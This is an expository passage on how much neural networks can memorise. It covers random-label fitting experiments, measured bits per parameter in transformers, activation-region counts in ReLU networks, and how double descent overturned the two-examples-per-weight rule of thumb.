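In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained four modern networks on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. The table gives their results without regularisation (measures such as weight decay that keep the weights small). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

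| Network | Parameters | Random training labels fitted | Test accuracy after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 ReLUs | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLUs | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

All four networks fitted the true labels perfectly. After training on random labels, their test accuracy was about 10%, or chance level. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for random labels as for true ones, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

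These networks are much larger than the constructions require. The network with one hidden layer has 2,352 inputs, and for images in general position the construction by Yun and colleagues needs about 125 ReLUs. The trained network had 512 ReLUs and still misclassified about 330 training images.

The inputs also affect how easily a network fits its training data. Convolutional networks began to fit images of pure noise sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit. Greater separation between inputs also reduces the number of parameters in the constructions by Vardi and colleagues.

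### The largest sample that training can fit

Zhang and colleagues showed that the capacity of these networks is around 50,000 images or more, but not where it ends. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, looked for the limit:

1. Train the network from random initial weights on a small random sample.
2. If it fits every label, start again from new random weights with a larger sample.
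3. If it fails, repeat the attempt with three other random seeds.
4. Record the largest sample that the network fitted perfectly.

To make sure training had finished, they also checked that the gradient was small, the loss had stopped falling, and the loss surface did not curve downwards in any direction. To have enough data, they generated 20 million synthetic images in ten classes.

With random labels, fully connected and convolutional networks fitted significantly fewer images than they had parameters, and the number they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. With the true labels, only the convolutional networks fitted more images than they had parameters. A network that has learned a rule for recognising a class does not have to store each image's label separately.

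Convolutional networks also fitted more random labels per parameter than fully connected networks or vision transformers, so generalisation does not fully explain their advantage. Adding layers used parameters more efficiently than widening existing ones, with both random and true labels. This agrees in direction with the theory of deep ReLU networks, but the gain was much smaller than a square-root saving.

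Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh and with the identity function, which makes the network linear. ReLU networks fitted the most images. Training reached a minimum with all three functions, so easier training does not fully explain the advantage of ReLU. They think better generalisation is the likely cause, but it cannot explain the advantage they also report with random labels. Wide two-layer trees also store more patterns per weight with ReLU than with tanh, but that model differs too much from a trained convolutional network to explain the result.

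Random labels became harder to fit when the researchers merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer classes, even though each label then carried less information. They suggest that merging forces the network to give very different images the same label, against its natural tendency.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a measurement that takes less compute. An extra output module learns random labels while the main network learns the correct ones. Across networks of different widths, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, the module's accuracy correlated strongly with the accuracy of a whole network trained on random labels.

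### Bits per parameter in language models

Counting labels is misleading when some labels carry more information than others. A random label from C classes carries log₂ C bits, so Cover's two binary labels per weight amount to two bits per weight. Language models predict tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of thousands, so each random token carries many bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the tokens were random, the models had nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. They calculated how many bits a trained model saves when it is used to compress its training data, and took the largest saving over all dataset sizes as the model's capacity.

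The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. This is evidence that training does not find solutions like bit extraction, which depends on high precision.

The 3.6 bits do not mean that a transformer weight does 1.8 times the work of a weight in Cover's unit, for three reasons:

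- **Number of labels.** At 11 bits per token, 3.6 bits are only about a third of a token per parameter, while Cover's unit fits two labels per weight.
- **Partial fits.** Cover's figure is the point at which a perfect fit becomes unlikely. Morris and colleagues also give credit for imperfect predictions on datasets too large to fit. By Cover's count, a threshold unit can save at most about log₂ C(N, d) bits on N random labels. This limit is 2 bits per weight at N = 2d, but 3.2 at N = 4d and 4.7 at N = 10d.
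- **Architecture.** Cover's theorem covers a single unit, and nothing in it limits a network with hidden layers to 2 bits per parameter.

Other measurements range from below 1 to about 5 bits.

| Study | Networks | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) | recurrent networks | random inputs and labels | 3 to 6, about 5 on average |
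| Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) | language models | synthetic biographies | 2 |
| Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues | convolutional networks with 8-bit weights | images with random labels | about 0.8 |
| Morris and colleagues | transformers with 1 to 8 layers | random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | transformers with 2 layers | random labels | 0.785 |
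| Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | transformers with 1 layer | random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 for large datasets |

The value for Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues follows from their finding that these networks fit one random label, worth 3.3 bits, for every four parameters.

Part of the spread comes from the amount of training. According to Basareh and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Song and Ye found that the time to memorise grows exponentially with the fraction of the capacity in use. By their fitted formula, a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and one that fills half takes about 3,100.

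#### Does transformer capacity grow exponentially with width?

Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest transformer that memorises N random facts perfectly. A fact is a triple such as (Paris, capital of, France), and the model must predict the third item from the first two. They tuned the training settings automatically and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The required width grew with the logarithm of N, reaching 19 for 49,920 facts. They conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width.

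This conclusion leaves out most of the parameters. The model stores a separate adjustable vector for every entity, and the number of entities grew in proportion to the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, these vectors had about 316,000 parameters and the rest of the network had 4,617. The facts contained about 700,000 bits, or 2.2 bits for each of the 321,000 parameters. When all parameters are counted, storage is linear in their number, as in earlier studies.

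A second experiment by the same authors supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With only 96 entities and 96 relations, the table was small and the width had to be 45. Counting all parameters, the first model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8. Changing the numbers of entities and relations moved parameters between the table and the rest of the network but hardly changed how much each parameter stored.

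Adding layers increased capacity less than the theory allows. At a fixed width of 8, the number of facts the networks fit grew at a rate consistent with the 0.65th power of the number of layers, so doubling the layers multiplied capacity by about 1.6. The fixed training budget may explain part of the shortfall, because deeper models used more of it before they converged.

### Activation regions after training

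The theoretical advantage of deep ReLU networks rests on the number of linear pieces, which can grow exponentially with depth. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) examined how many pieces networks have in practice by counting activation regions, the parts of the input space in which the same units are active. A network has at least as many activation regions as linear pieces, so a network with few regions also has few pieces. Counts from different papers may not be comparable, because *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) identifies six definitions of a linear region in common use.

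Hanin and Rolnick proved that, within a cube of fixed size, a network with random weights, n units and d inputs has on average at most n^d/d! regions, up to a constant factor. The bound does not depend on depth. Their earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), showed that the average number of regions along a line grows only linearly with the number of units.

A deep network gets many linear regions only if its units switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves. Each unit's weighted sum must then cross zero many times, which requires either very steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights. Tent maps are designed to have this coordination, which random weights almost never have.

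The proof requires conditions on slopes and biases that training could break, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. They used a network with three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and replaced some of the labels of handwritten digits with random ones. Along lines through the input space, the network had about as many regions as units, 96, and stayed close to this number throughout training. Memorising more random labels raised it only slightly. The theoretical upper limit along a line for this architecture is 33³ = 35,937 regions. For random points in the plane with random labels, the count started near 96²/2 = 4,608 and rose by no more than a small constant factor.

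They infer that depth may help mainly by making training easier, not by allowing more complex functions. Setting the weights differently can change this result. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restricted the weights so that a network of depth L has exactly 2^L linear regions throughout training. For convex functions of one variable, their networks were several orders of magnitude more accurate than randomly initialised ones. The extension to several inputs is preliminary.

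### Two examples per weight

Cover's curve led to a rule of thumb in pattern recognition that a classifier needs at least two training examples per feature, or equivalently per weight, to generalise.

The rule is reasonable because, with fewer than two examples per weight, a hyperplane can fit almost any labels, so a perfect fit is not evidence that it has found a pattern. A new point is also almost certain to be ambiguous in Cover's sense. Experience with linear classifiers also seemed to support the rule, since adding features to a fixed training set often made predictions worse.

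Robert Duin taught the rule to hundreds of students for 25 years, but stopped when neural networks and support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from both classes, gave good results in violation of it. Duin had already argued in *Classifiers in almost empty spaces* (2000) that such methods make reliable classifiers possible with very small samples. On the blog 37steps, which objects to Cover's assumption that all labellings are equally probable, Duin explains that real labels are not random because people choose problems and measurements that make sense, so similar objects usually belong to the same class.

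A classifier can predict new data well even when its perfect fit to the training data is not evidence that it will. It would predict poorly only if the labels were random or if training picked arbitrarily among the hyperplanes that fit.

Zhang and colleagues' networks are counterexamples to the rule. Their Inception network was trained on 50,000 images, or 0.03 per weight, whereas the rule would require 3.3 million. It fitted the training labels exactly and still classified 85.75% of new images correctly, or 89% with regularisation. All four networks had similar numbers of parameters and could fit random labels almost perfectly, yet their test accuracies ranged from 51% to 86%. Capacity therefore cannot explain which of them generalise well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the same experiments that these networks generalise without being restricted, even in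 effect, to a simple class of functions.

Networks that fit wrong labels exactly do generalise worse. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but test error rose steadily towards chance level as the share of random labels grew.

Linear models show why the rule seemed to work. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, analysed least-squares prediction with a growing number of features. The test error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples, then falls again towards its minimum as the number of features grows. An experimenter who stops near the peak sees the deterioration that the rule predicts. This curve is now called double descent, but it was observed before it had that name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Duin with the first such curves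 on real data.

Where the peak occurs depends on the training method. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that with the squared hinge loss, a variant of the support vector machine loss, the peak typically occurs when there are more examples than features. Cover's count makes this plausible, since a linear classifier can still separate random labels when there are almost twice as many examples as weights.

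The ratio of data to capacity still matters in some settings. When Morris and colleagues trained language models on real text, predictions on new text began to improve only once the training data contained more bits than the model could store. They suggest that a model that cannot store every example has to use what the examples have in common.

Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, a task with an exact rule. Models large enough to memorise every training example still learned the rule without first memorising the data, as long as learning the rule took fewer passes through the data than memorising the same number of random labels. Larger models memorised faster, and beyond a certain size they fitted the training examples first and generalised only later.
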